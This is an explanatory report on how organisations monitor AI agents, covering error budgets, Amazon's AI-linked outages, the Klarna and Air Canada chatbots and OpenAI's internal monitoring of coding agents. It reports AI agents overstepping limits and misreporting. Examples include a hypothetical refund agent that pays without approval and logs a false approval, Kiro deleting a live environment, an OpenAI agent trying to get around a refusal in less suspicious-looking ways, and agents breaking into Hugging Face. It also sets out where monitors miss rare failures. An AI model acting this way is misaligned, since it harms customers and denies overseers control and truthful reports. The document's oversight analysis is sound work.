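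Stopping an agent can also cause harm. If it is halfway through a batch of payments, some customers will have their money and others will not. Meghji recommended that the bank first slow the agent down, then restrict what it can do, then require a person's approval, and shut it off only as a last resort. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former technology executive at Bank of America, told American Banker that banks need to rehearse stopping an AI system, including who has the authority to do so, what triggers the decision, what replaces the system, and who informs the regulator and the customers. He does not consider an off switch a control unless the bank has tested it in production.

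## Software operations: separate operators or builders on call

A bank's model risk team can usually take weeks to reach a decision, but someone has to act within minutes when an online shop stops taking orders. Software companies have therefore argued for decades about who should be on call. Google has a separate team on call for many of its services, while Amazon uses the developers who wrote the software. Both arrangements long predate AI agents, and a company that releases an agent will probably copy one of them.

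### Google's reliability engineers

Google calls the work site reliability engineering. The engineers who keep services such as Gmail running are on a separate team from the developers who add features. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on the subject, describes the conflict this creates. Google judges developers largely on how fast they release new code, and it judges reliability engineers on whether the service stays up. Any release can break something, so the reliability engineers have a reason to resist releases. The teams also have different knowledge, since the developers know how much work a release took and the reliability engineers know how the service behaves in use.

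Google has the two teams agree on an error budget. Without one they would haggle, and Google admits that the result might only show who negotiates better. Suppose the product managers want a service to work 99.9% of the time. It can then be down for 43.2 of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month. If one bad release takes it down for 30 minutes and another for 10, 3.2 minutes remain for the rest of the month. The developers can release new code as long as some of the budget is left. Once it runs out, releases stop for a while and the engineers work on making the service more reliable.

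Google usually sets quarterly availability targets and counts failed requests instead of minutes of downtime, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always up. A service that receives 2.5 million requests a day can fail up to 250 of them and still meet a 99.99% target.

The budget gives developers a reason to be careful, since a careless release in the first week can prevent a launch in the fourth. Google's monitoring system takes the measurements, so neither team can dispute them. Google concedes that this arrangement works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop launches. The engineers can also put pressure on developers by handing back a service that breaks so often that it takes up too much of their time. Its developers then have to answer the alerts themselves.

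Google plans for some failures because each further improvement in reliability costs more and brings in less. For a service that earns $1 million, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth about $900. Google also treats its reliability target as a ceiling, because a service that stays far above it is probably adding features too slowly.

### "You build it, you run it"

Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, described the opposite arrangement in *A Conversation with Werner Vogels*, a 2006 interview with the computer scientist Jim Gray. By 2001 Amazon's website had become one huge program that was hard to change and whose parts had no clear owner. The company split it into hundreds of small services and gave each one a team that designed, built and ran it.

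Vogels complained that in the traditional model developers throw their software over a wall to the operations staff and forget about it. At Amazon, he said, "You build it, you run it." He argued that this brings developers into daily contact with their running software and its customers. He also said it had greatly improved the quality of the services, but he gave no figures. In a blog comment from the same year, which the post *Werner Vogels* reproduces, he wrote that Amazon had no separate operations department and that running one's own software was "painful at times".

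The disruption of being on call is presumably part of the purpose. A developer woken twice in a week by the same fault will want to fix it for good, whereas an operator who can't change the code can only restart the service and file a report. Amazon also had many of its staff answer customers' calls and emails every two years, and Vogels said that customer service statistics gave an early sign of mistakes.

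But this feedback only works if a developer learns of the failure through an alert or a complaint. When the refund agent paid out £180 without approval and recorded a false approval, no alert went off and the customer left a five-star rating, so a developer on call would not have found out.

### An error budget for an agent

In theory, an error budget is easy to apply to an agent. If the shop wants 99% of its refund agent's results to be correct, the agent may make 500 errors in 50,000 tasks, which take it about 17 days. Suppose it has made 400 by the end of the tenth day. At that rate it will use up the budget on the thirteenth, so the builders should stop adding features and find out what is wrong.

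Stopping releases may not be enough, though, because an agent can get worse even when its builders have changed nothing. For example, the supplier of the underlying model may update it, or customers may start making a new kind of request. The shop would therefore need to restrict the agent itself when the budget runs out, perhaps by lowering its refund limit from £100 to £20 or by sending some requests to people.

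A larger problem is that a single error count doesn't show how serious each error is. Google gives the example of an app that stores people's contacts. Profile pictures that sometimes fail to load could produce the same number of errors as a fault that shows one user's private contacts to another. The first fault annoys users and engineers should fix it soon, but for the second, Google thinks it appropriate to take the whole service down while engineers look for the cause.

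Suppose the shop tests two refund agents on 50,000 tasks each. The first makes 450 errors, all clumsy replies or delivery dates that are wrong by a day. The second makes 40, and each time it sends one customer's name and address to another customer. The first agent has used 90% of its budget and the second 8%, so this measure favours the second agent even though its errors are more serious.

The shop could give each error a weight, so that a leaked address counts as much as 100 clumsy replies. But then an agent could make up for a leak by writing better emails. Separate limits avoid this, and they might look like this:

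| Kind of error | Limit in 50,000 tasks | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy reply or slightly wrong date | 500 | The builders stop adding features and fix the cause |
| Wrong refund within the agent's £100 limit | 50 | A person approves every refund over £20 |
| Refund without the required approval | 1 | The agent loses access to the payment system |
| One customer's data sent to another | 1 | The agent stops |

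Limits this low are hard to enforce from a sample. If 40 of the 50,000 traces contain a leaked address, a reviewer who reads 500 chosen at random has about a two-in-three chance of missing all 40. In practice, an automatic rule or an AI monitor has to check every run for the rare and serious errors.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as an error. Google can call its monitoring system a neutral third party because a machine can usually recognise a failed request easily. Whether a refund was correct is often a matter of judgement, and if the builders make that judgement, they control how much of their own error budget is left. An AI monitor could do the counting, but even a low rate of false errors would greatly inflate the count. If the agent makes exactly 500 errors and the monitor wrongly marks 1% of the other 49,500 runs as errors, it adds 495 false errors and nearly doubles the count.

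Google's idea of a ceiling also applies here. An agent that passes every request to a supervisor will make hardly any errors, but it will save the shop no work. If the refund agent never comes near its limit for clumsy replies, the shop should check how many requests it passes to a supervisor.

### Evidence on outside approval

The best-known evidence against giving outsiders control over developers comes from DORA, a software delivery research programme that is now part of Google. Many companies require a board or senior manager from outside the team to approve each software change. DORA found that this slowed teams down, and found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with a smaller share of changes causing failures in use. It recommends automated tests and review by colleagues instead.

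Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes a stronger version from *Accelerate*, a book based on the same research. Teams that needed outside approval released less often and took longer both to get a change to users and to restore service after a failure. The book concludes that such approval is worse than no approval process. According to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

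These findings come from surveys. The *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) drew on six years of answers from more than 31,000 professionals about how their teams worked and performed. The researchers used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar cases, to sort teams into performance levels, then looked for the practices associated with each level.

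The survey is large, but its respondents all reported on themselves, and it can't easily separate cause from effect. A company may set up an approval board because it has had bad outages. If boards tend to appear where software is fragile, and those companies then have the same change fail rate as others, the boards may have helped. The finding that boards slow delivery is easier to believe, because a change that has to wait for a meeting arrives later.

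We can infer little about monitoring from the finding about change fail rates. An approval board has to predict whether a change will cause trouble, usually from a written description by someone who wants it approved, whereas a monitor who reads traces sees what the agent did. Approval also delays every change, while monitoring delays nothing until someone decides to step in. And change fail rates include only the failures that somebody noticed, while the main reason to have separate monitors is to find failures that nobody else notices.

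The finding about restoring service probably does carry over. If the shop's builders need another team's permission to repair a broken agent, customers will wait longer for their refunds. DORA's results also apply fairly directly wherever someone outside the team must approve each of an agent's actions.

### The outages at Amazon

In 2026 the press linked several failures at Amazon to AI coding tools. Amazon rejected most of this.

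The first took place in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the account. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment, which interrupted the service for 13 hours. The newspaper's sources said that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it and could make the change without the approval normally required from a second person. A senior employee called this outage and another one involving an AI tool "small but entirely foreseeable".

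Amazon replied that the cause was user error. It said an engineer's role had the wrong access rights, and the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also said the interruption affected only a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the other outage had happened elsewhere in Amazon. After the December interruption, the company began requiring a colleague's review for access to live systems.

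The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because in both, somebody used an agent with broader permissions than it should have had. Amazon is right that the permissions were at fault. Monitoring would have done little to prevent the outage, because an agent can delete an environment long before a person has read the trace. Narrower permissions or a second person's approval might have prevented it.

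The next failures hit Amazon's shop in March 2026. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a trend of incidents. According to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026), the newspaper later reported that someone had deleted this reference before the meeting. Amazon replied publicly that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. It said that in that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have.

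According to a Business Insider report based on internal documents and relayed by NDTV, Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed to an outage on 2 March that caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Another outage on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders, after someone deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval. The much larger outage may therefore have had nothing to do with AI.

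Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. According to NDTV, two people had to review each change, engineers had to record it in an internal approval tool, and an automated system applied the rules of Amazon's central reliability engineers. Particle.news' *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages* adds that executives audited the systems. The Financial Times had reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to sign off changes made with AI, but Amazon denies this. The reports of the reset and Amazon's denial may well both be accurate, since the reset seems to have covered changes to these systems whether or not an engineer had used AI.

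The company that made "you build it, you run it" famous therefore added central rules to it, at least for a time. Most of these measures check a change before it goes live. None of the reported measures assigns anyone to read the coding agents' traces, as OpenAI does for its own agents. There also seem to be no public figures on whether the reset made outages less frequent.

Extra reviewers help only if they read the code. An Amazon engineer told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, that some people now depend on AI so heavily that they no longer check its code. Engineers also told the Financial Times that their units had more urgent incidents each day after job cuts, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages.

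### What each arrangement does well for agents

Vogels's argument assumed that the developer on call wrote the software and knows it. Coding agents weaken that assumption, because an engineer may be on call for code that an agent wrote and a colleague skimmed, while the people who built the agent work in another department and never hear about the outage. The builders of a refund agent know their system better, because they wrote its instructions and connected its tools, but they usually didn't make the model and can't always explain what it does.

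Builders on call are well placed to repair an agent that has stopped working, but they are much less suited to catching failures that nobody complains about. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, reports that a failed coding project using Anthropic's Claude cost Amazon $1.8 million and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. That averages roughly $12,000 a day. An automatic spending alert could have caught it without a separate team, but somebody would have had to set one up.

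A company's incentives also affect how closely builders monitor their agents. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo to Amazon's engineers, admits that the company has sometimes measured AI use by adoption or by tokens, the units of text a model processes. The memo calls such measures deeply flawed and favours long-term results, though it adds that the measures have tracked results well so far. A team that gets credit for running its agents a lot has little reason to check whether all the runs were useful.

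A separate team like Google's is better at holding builders to a limit they would like to exceed. It can also look across services. When an Amazon engineer followed advice from an outdated wiki, the team whose system broke could see its own outage, but someone with access to every team's traces could have found other engineers who had received advice from the same page and warned them before they used it. Google's engineers gained this kind of view of live services by working on them, and a monitoring team that only receives reports would not have it.

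Some of the benefit may not require a separate team. TechBeacon's *SRE in practice* argues that error budgets can work without one if developers and product owners have the discipline to stop releasing when the budget is used up. That is plausible for downtime, which a machine can measure, but much less so for unauthorised refunds. For those errors, the shop should have someone other than the builders set the limit and decide which runs count against it.

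The organisation also needs a rule for restarting an agent. After a technical fault, the builders should be able to restart the refund agent without asking anyone, since DORA's findings suggest that outside permission would mainly add delay. But if the agent has sent one customer's address to another, the delay is worthwhile, and the monitoring team should see evidence that the builders have fixed the cause before the agent handles another request.

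## Monitoring customer service agents: Klarna and Air Canada

A wrong answer from a customer service agent sets off no alert, and the customer may not find out for weeks. The people who monitor these agents have to look for mistakes, so it matters what they measure and who chose the measures. Klarna, a Swedish bank known for buy-now-pay-later loans, published impressive figures about its AI assistant in 2024. A year later its chief executive said the company had given too much weight to cost.

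### What Klarna announced in 2024

Klarna launched its customer service assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models, in February 2024. It answers customers' questions and handles refunds and returns. Klarna announced the first month's results before the end of February, and Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant's success seemed to have changed how the company hired. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Klarna*, a page promoting OpenAI's work for the bank.

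| What Klarna announced | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|
| 2.3 million conversations, or two-thirds of customer service chats | Whether customers got what they needed |
| The work of 700 full-time agents | How Klarna calculated this |
| Customer satisfaction on par with human agents | Whether the assistant and the staff had equally hard questions |
| 25% fewer repeat inquiries | How many customers gave up instead of asking again |
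| Under 2 minutes to resolve a problem, down from 11 | Who decided that a problem was resolved |
| An estimated $40 million improvement in profit for 2024 | What Klarna would have spent without the assistant |

The fall in repeat inquiries is the most useful of these, because customers rarely write again once they have what they need. The satisfaction figure is harder to interpret. Suppose human staff satisfy 90% of customers with easy questions and 70% of those with hard ones. If the company then gives the easy questions to an assistant that satisfies 75% of those customers, the assistant will score five points higher than the staff, who now answer only the hard questions, even though fewer customers with easy questions are satisfied than before.

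Klarna's announcement did not give an error rate, the number of customers who asked for a person and failed to reach one, or satisfaction by type of problem.

In May 2025 a Klarna spokesperson told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that the assistant handled two-thirds of inquiries, had improved response times by 82% and had cut repeat issues by 25%. All three figures match those for the first month (a fall from 11 minutes to 2 is 82%). Either the assistant's performance had barely changed in fifteen months, or Klarna was still quoting its first-month results.

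### How automation can rise while service gets worse

Companies often track containment, the share of chats that an agent closes without passing them to a person. A high share saves money, but it can rise for bad reasons. Suppose that in the spring, to raise it, the team that builds the kitchen appliance shop's agent hides the button that connects customers to staff and tells the agent to make two more attempts before handing anyone over.

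| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chats the agent closed alone | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Problems the agent solved | 5,400 | 5,600 |
| Chats the agent passed to staff | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Problems the staff solved | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| Customers left with a problem | 1,000 | 2,600 |

Containment has risen from 60% to 80%, staff handle half as many chats, and the agent solves 200 more problems than before. The builders could truthfully report all of this to their manager and might never calculate the last row, which shows that the number of customers left with a problem has more than doubled.

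Unhappy customers can even make an agent look more productive. If a company uses the number of chats its agent handles to estimate how many employees the agent replaces, a customer who asks the same question in three separate chats and then gives up raises that estimate.

Standard monitoring software doesn't necessarily catch false answers. Salesforce's *Agentforce Studio’s New Health Monitoring Tool Aims to Catch ‘Silent Failures’* describes a dashboard with three main measures: the share of responses that fail, the delay before a response, and the share of sessions that the agent hands to a person, which Salesforce presents as a way to track containment and return on investment. None of these shows whether an answer is true. If the agent promptly tells a customer something false and she leaves without asking for a person, the chat looks healthy on all three. Staff can read the full record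 of a session, but they would need a reason beyond these measures to choose that one.

### Cost, quality and the return of human staff

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people for customer service again. He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and "what you end up having is lower quality". According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Klarna had paused hiring for more than a year. It was now testing a group of remote workers who could log in as Uber drivers do, and it hoped they would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced human agents. Ivanova (2025) reported the news in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* alongside an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return.

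Klarna kept the assistant, though. Siemiatkowski clarified his remarks later that month, according to *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* by March (2025). In November he credited the assistant with the work of 853 full-time agents and savings of $60 million. Shortly before Klarna sold shares to the public in September, three unnamed employees had said that the company told some of their colleagues it no longer needed their roles and redirected them to customer support, according to Briefly's *Klarna is reassigning engineers and marketers to customer support*.

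It is unclear how Klarna found out that quality had suffered. In its results for the first quarter of 2025, the company reported no drop in consumer satisfaction since the assistant's launch. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant could not handle more complicated questions. Both accounts may be right, because if most customers have simple questions and like fast answers, average satisfaction can hold steady while people with difficult problems get worse service. Siemiatkowski may also have been thinking of the outsourced human support, since he then promised to invest in its quality.

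The savings are also difficult to check. Fintech Takes, a financial technology publication, found in Klarna's share prospectus that its customer service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. Klarna launched the assistant only in February 2024, so the larger fall came before it. In the third quarter of 2025 these costs were $50 million, 19% more than the $42 million of a year earlier. The number of active users grew by 32%, however, so the assistant may well have kept costs lower than they would otherwise have been. Nobody outside the company can calculate the saving, because Klarna chose what to compare its costs with and has not explained that comparison.

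In February 2026 Klarna reported revenue per employee of $1.24 million and a 49% fall in headcount since 2022. In its second-quarter results, Klarna (2026) quoted Siemiatkowski as saying that the company measures its progress in "transaction margin dollars", roughly what it earns on transactions after their direct costs. These are reasonable measures of efficiency for shareholders, but a customer who accepts a wrong answer and goes away probably costs Klarna less than one who argues with a member of staff for half an hour.

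### Who checks Klarna's assistant

The public record does not show whether Klarna has a separate team monitoring the assistant. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* describes the company's controls at length, but its chapters on governance and on consumers do not mention a team that reads the assistant's conversations. They also do not identify who chose the measures Klarna published or who checked them.

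Klarna has the three lines of defence that banks usually have. Its Risk Control and Compliance functions are independent of the business managers, test controls themselves, and report to both the chief executive and the board. The board appoints and dismisses their heads and sets the heads' pay. On paper, then, Klarna has people with an independent reporting line who could monitor the assistant. It is unknown whether they can read its full conversations, have their own tools for doing so, or could switch it off.

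Klarna surveys customers after they contact its first-line support by phone or chat, asking whether support resolved their issue and how satisfied they were. Its annual report gives no scores for either question, and Klarna has set no targets with deadlines for its effects on consumers. For 2025 it used a European exemption that let it publish a summary instead of the full disclosures about consumers, so it may do a good deal of monitoring that it doesn't describe.

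The report is more specific about the people who answer customers on Klarna's behalf. Klarna reviews its outside service providers' performance figures with their managers every week. At least once a year, it visits their sites and examines customer satisfaction results, among other things. "Vendor quality assurance teams" evaluate cases involving vulnerable customers, such as people who are ill or recently bereaved, to check that the support was fair and appropriate. Klarna mentions these teams in a passage about how staff and human agents treat vulnerable customers. It does not mention a similar team for the assistant, which Klarna says has handled most of its chats.

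The assistant's work may soon become riskier. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announces a new assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that finds and buys products for the customer and handles returns and restaurant bookings. Klarna opened a waiting list on 17 November, and PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026) describes the project as a test. When Klarna makes a major change, the owner of the change leads the risk assessment, and the control functions can challenge it. That may work well before a launch, but somebody still has to check afterwards whether the assistant bought what the customer asked for.

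### A false answer from Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt asked the website's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out applications after the journey.

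Moffatt bought two tickets at the full price and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada refused, and the two sides exchanged emails into February. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, 89 days after the chatbot conversation, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The decision does not mention any attempt to find other customers who had received the same answer.

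Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

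The ruling has limits. Business Law Today points out that it came from a tribunal, not a court, but still presents it as a useful reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. It also only gave information, whereas the shop's refund agent could make the same false promise and then pay the refund.

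Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. This standard is the most important part of Rivers's ruling for monitoring. A company with records of regular checks and the resulting corrections would have at least some evidence of reasonable care to show a tribunal, although Rivers did not discuss how much checking would be enough.

### Reading a random sample

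The simplest way to monitor conversations is to read a random sample. This gives an unbiased estimate of how common each kind of mistake is, but it often misses rare ones. Suppose the shop's agent handles 100,000 chats in a little over a month and gets 0.1% of them, or 100 chats, seriously wrong. A reviewer who reads a random 1%, or 1,000 chats, has about a 37% chance of finding none of the bad ones. This is because each chat has a 99.9% chance of being fine, and 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 0.37.

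The reviewer has to read about 3,000 chats to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one. The table is based on an assumed reading time of four minutes per chat.

| Chats read | Bad chats the reviewer should expect to find | Chance of finding none | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.3 | 74% | 20 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 67 hours |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5% | 200 hours |
| 5,000 | 5 | Under 1% | 333 hours |

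Even if a reviewer reads 1,000 chats and finds no serious mistake, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 300 in every 100,000 customers.

These results depend almost entirely on how many chats the reviewer reads, rather than their share of the total. If Klarna's assistant also got 0.1% of its 2.3 million first-month conversations seriously wrong, reading 3,000 randomly chosen ones would again give a 95% chance of finding a mistake, although that is only 0.13% of the total. A large company can therefore find out that it has a problem by reading relatively few chats, but it still won't know which other 2,300 or so customers it has misled.

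The sample has to include chats that customers abandoned halfway. Builders might leave these out as incomplete, but they probably include many of the worst chats.

### Looking where mistakes are likely

Reviewers can find more mistakes for the same effort if they concentrate on topics where mistakes are more common. Suppose all 100 of those bad chats are among 2,000 about one topic, such as refunds after a bereavement. One in twenty chats on that topic then contains a mistake, so a reviewer needs to read only about 60 of them for a 95% chance of finding one, instead of 3,000 chats from all topics.

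Good candidates for targeted review include conversations about money or deadlines, ones in which the customer repeats a question, and any topic on which the company has recently changed its policy. Air Canada's bereavement fares would have been an obvious choice, since the rules are unusual and the customers are under stress. But a targeted sample covers only topics that somebody has thought of, and it can't show how common mistakes are overall. A monitoring team also needs to read some conversations at random, partly to discover new topics to target.

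### Scoring conversations

Without written criteria, reviewers tend to reward politeness. For the refund agent, the criteria might cover whether every statement about the shop's rules was correct, and whether the agent did what it said it would, had the authority to do so, and responded properly if the customer asked for a person. The shop can test the criteria by having two people score the same 50 chats separately. If they disagree on 15 of them, the criteria are probably too vague.

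The scorer also needs the company's policies. Anyone who read only Moffatt's conversation would have found the chatbot's answer clear, kind and helpful, and might have given it full marks. To see the mistake, they had to compare the answer with the page it linked to. Reviewers who recognise only half of the seriously wrong chats they read need to read about 6,000 chats, instead of 3,000, to have the same chance of catching one.

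A model can also score the chats. It could compare every promise about a refund with the current policy page, so the mistakes it recognises would not be missed because a chat wasn't sampled. People should then score some of the same chats, including ones the model passed, because models that score other models have their own biases.

One of the chatbot's builders could have compared its answers with Air Canada's policies and found the contradiction in an afternoon, without a separate team. The case is a good reason to assign somebody to check a chatbot's answers, but weak evidence that this person must be independent of the builders. Independence matters more when the company has to decide whether to tell customers about an error.

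### Learning from complaints

Klarna records every complaint, classifies it by its main cause and reports on trends each month. Air Canada staff could have found the false answer sooner by doing the same. Moffatt's application on 17 November was itself a warning, because it was for something the airline's policy did not allow. If several customers had applied after their journeys, staff could have asked what had led them to think they could.

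But complaints reveal some mistakes much better than others. If an agent wrongly promises a refund, the customer finds out when the company refuses to pay, but a customer wrongly told that she isn't entitled to one may believe it and never complain. Monitors who rely on complaints will therefore mostly find mistakes that favour the customer, and may make the agent stricter when it is already too strict.

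Klarna's customers can complain by phone, letter, email or social media, or through the AI assistant. If the assistant treats a complaint about itself as an ordinary question, Klarna may never count it. A reviewer could search the conversations for angry messages and check whether each one led to a recorded complaint.

### Checking handovers and outcomes

Klarna's customers can ask the assistant for a human agent or request a callback on the company's website. A handover rate doesn't show how well this works, so monitors should measure how many customers asked for a person, how long they waited, and how many left before anyone answered. They should also check that the human agent received the earlier conversation, so that customers don't have to explain the problem twice. A simple test is to pose as a customer once a week and try to reach a member of staff.

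An agent can also hand over too many chats, so reviewers should read some that it handed over and some that it kept, and judge whether each decision was correct.

The last step is to find out whether the customer's problem was solved. Surveys like Klarna's help, but many customers don't answer them, and those who do may answer too early. If Air Canada had asked Moffatt on 11 November whether the chatbot had answered the question, Moffatt would truthfully have said yes. For many requests, a company can check its own records instead. If the shop's agent tells a customer her refund is on its way, the monitors can check a week later whether the payment system sent it.

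The result also depends on how long the monitors wait and what they count as a customer coming back. Moffatt returned after six days, through an application form, so monitors who counted only repeat chats within three days would have recorded his original chat as a success.

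## OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI's staff use AI agents to write and test software. These agents can access some of the company's systems, read the code behind its safeguards and, in some cases, try to change those safeguards. A misbehaving agent could therefore do far more damage than one that handles refunds for a shop. In March 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it monitors these agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) summarises that account.

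Few companies have published information about monitoring the AI agents they use internally. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* lists only OpenAI and Anthropic as having done so. GovAI is a research centre that studies how companies and governments should manage AI.

### From the end of a session to a human reviewer

Suppose an OpenAI engineer asks a coding agent to find out why a nightly job keeps failing. The agent works for two hours. When it lacks permission to open a folder, it tries to reach the files in other ways, gives up, and repairs the job without them. The engineer sees that the job now works and goes home.

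When the session ends, an AI monitor reads the full trace of the conversation, including the developer's and the engineer's instructions, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The monitor looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the engineer wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules. OpenAI built it on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its own models, so critics could object that the model is in effect watching itself.

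Within 30 minutes of a session's end, the monitor categorises any suspicious traces, rates their severity and alerts investigators. The Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team review the escalated cases. People see only the traces that look problematic, and OpenAI argues that this limits how much of its employees' work others read.

In one of the real cases, which resembles the engineer's, an agent met a refusal and tried several ways around it, some of which would have made its actions look less suspicious. It finally settled on an approach that respected the restriction, so its user might well have had nothing to complain about. OpenAI found that the wording of the agent's standing instructions had encouraged the attempts to get around the refusal, and rewrote them. The monitoring led to a change in the agent, as effective challenge should. Similar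 incidents became rarer but did not stop.

### The first five months

By March the system had been running for five months and had covered tens of millions of traces. Less than 0.1% of the coding traffic went unmonitored, mainly in unusual or local setups. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many because staff had deliberately provoked the agents to test them. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues a plan of its own. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported, along with others that nobody had reported.

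If the total was 20 million traces, about one in 20,000 caused a moderate alert. That is roughly seven alerts a day, few enough for a small team to read each one properly.

The coverage figure describes only coding work, so it could be high even if other agents were not monitored. In its technical report on its agents' intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI admits that its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding and not on research workloads, such as training and testing. The agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test, so they were doing work that OpenAI's monitoring had not concentrated on.

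The absence of top-severity cases is even harder to interpret. It may mean that no agent schemed, or that the monitor missed the ones that did. OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how often its monitor misses misbehaviour in ordinary work.

Reading a random sample of unflagged traces would hardly help, because it would usually miss anything so rare. Companies therefore plant artificial cases and count how many the monitor catches. In one such test, an agent tried to sabotage changes to code, and OpenAI's latest monitor performed perfectly. OpenAI says the test was easier than real use in several respects.

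### Whom the reviewers report to

OpenAI does not tell outsiders how independent its reviewers are, but its job advertisements and the news coverage of its reorganisations reveal part of the structure.

OpenAI's job posting *Researcher, Safety Oversight* places the Safety Oversight research team within the larger Safety Systems group. The person hired would build AI monitors and design the exercises that test whether the safety systems work. The team is therefore separate from the engineers who build coding agents, but it builds the monitor. If it also grades the monitor, it has the same conflict of interest as any other team that grades its own work.

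OpenAI has a separate security organisation. Another OpenAI job advert, *Global Detection and Response Lead*, places detection and response there, so the incident team that reviews flagged traces probably belongs to it. This is a strength, since a manager who wanted to play down a case would have to persuade people in two parts of the company.

The leadership of OpenAI's safety teams changed repeatedly in 2026. The Information reported that in March the chief executive, Sam Altman, gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres. In July the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems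 when Johannes Heidecke left.

A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson, who said the team still existed and that the leaders of its work on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, now described as head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report, but it and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams had taken charge of particular risks.

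Safety Oversight therefore seems to report to Jain, and Jain to Glaese, who is also responsible for research. Chen argued that this involves safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. Critics reply that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less power to delay a product.

Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different jobs. People who build monitors need to know the models well and get early access to them, and working inside the research division probably helps with both. But if the reviewers who decide whether to withdraw an agent also work there, their boss is responsible for the research that a withdrawal would delay. Banks normally avoid a similar conflict by not putting their model risk team under the head of trading.

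Some of the overlap occurs at team level. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Oversight and System Mitigations* describes a team in Safety Systems that trains agents to behave safely, measures whether the training worked, and builds the controls that oversee them. Its members also work closely with engineers on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This lets the team quickly turn a failure into a training example, but it also means the team measures the results of its own training, even when they are disappointing.

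Instability in the safety teams may matter as much as the reporting line. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several departures from safety and alignment posts, including Heidecke's, and relays a Wired report of a messy reorganisation among the teams that oversee alignment for the strongest models. Reviewers need standing to get changes made, which is hard to build under a new manager.

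Above the teams, OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group of safety leaders from across the company, which makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. The board of the OpenAI Foundation has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees the company's practices independently of management. It is unclear whether a reviewer who disagrees with a manager about a flagged trace could take the disagreement directly to that committee.

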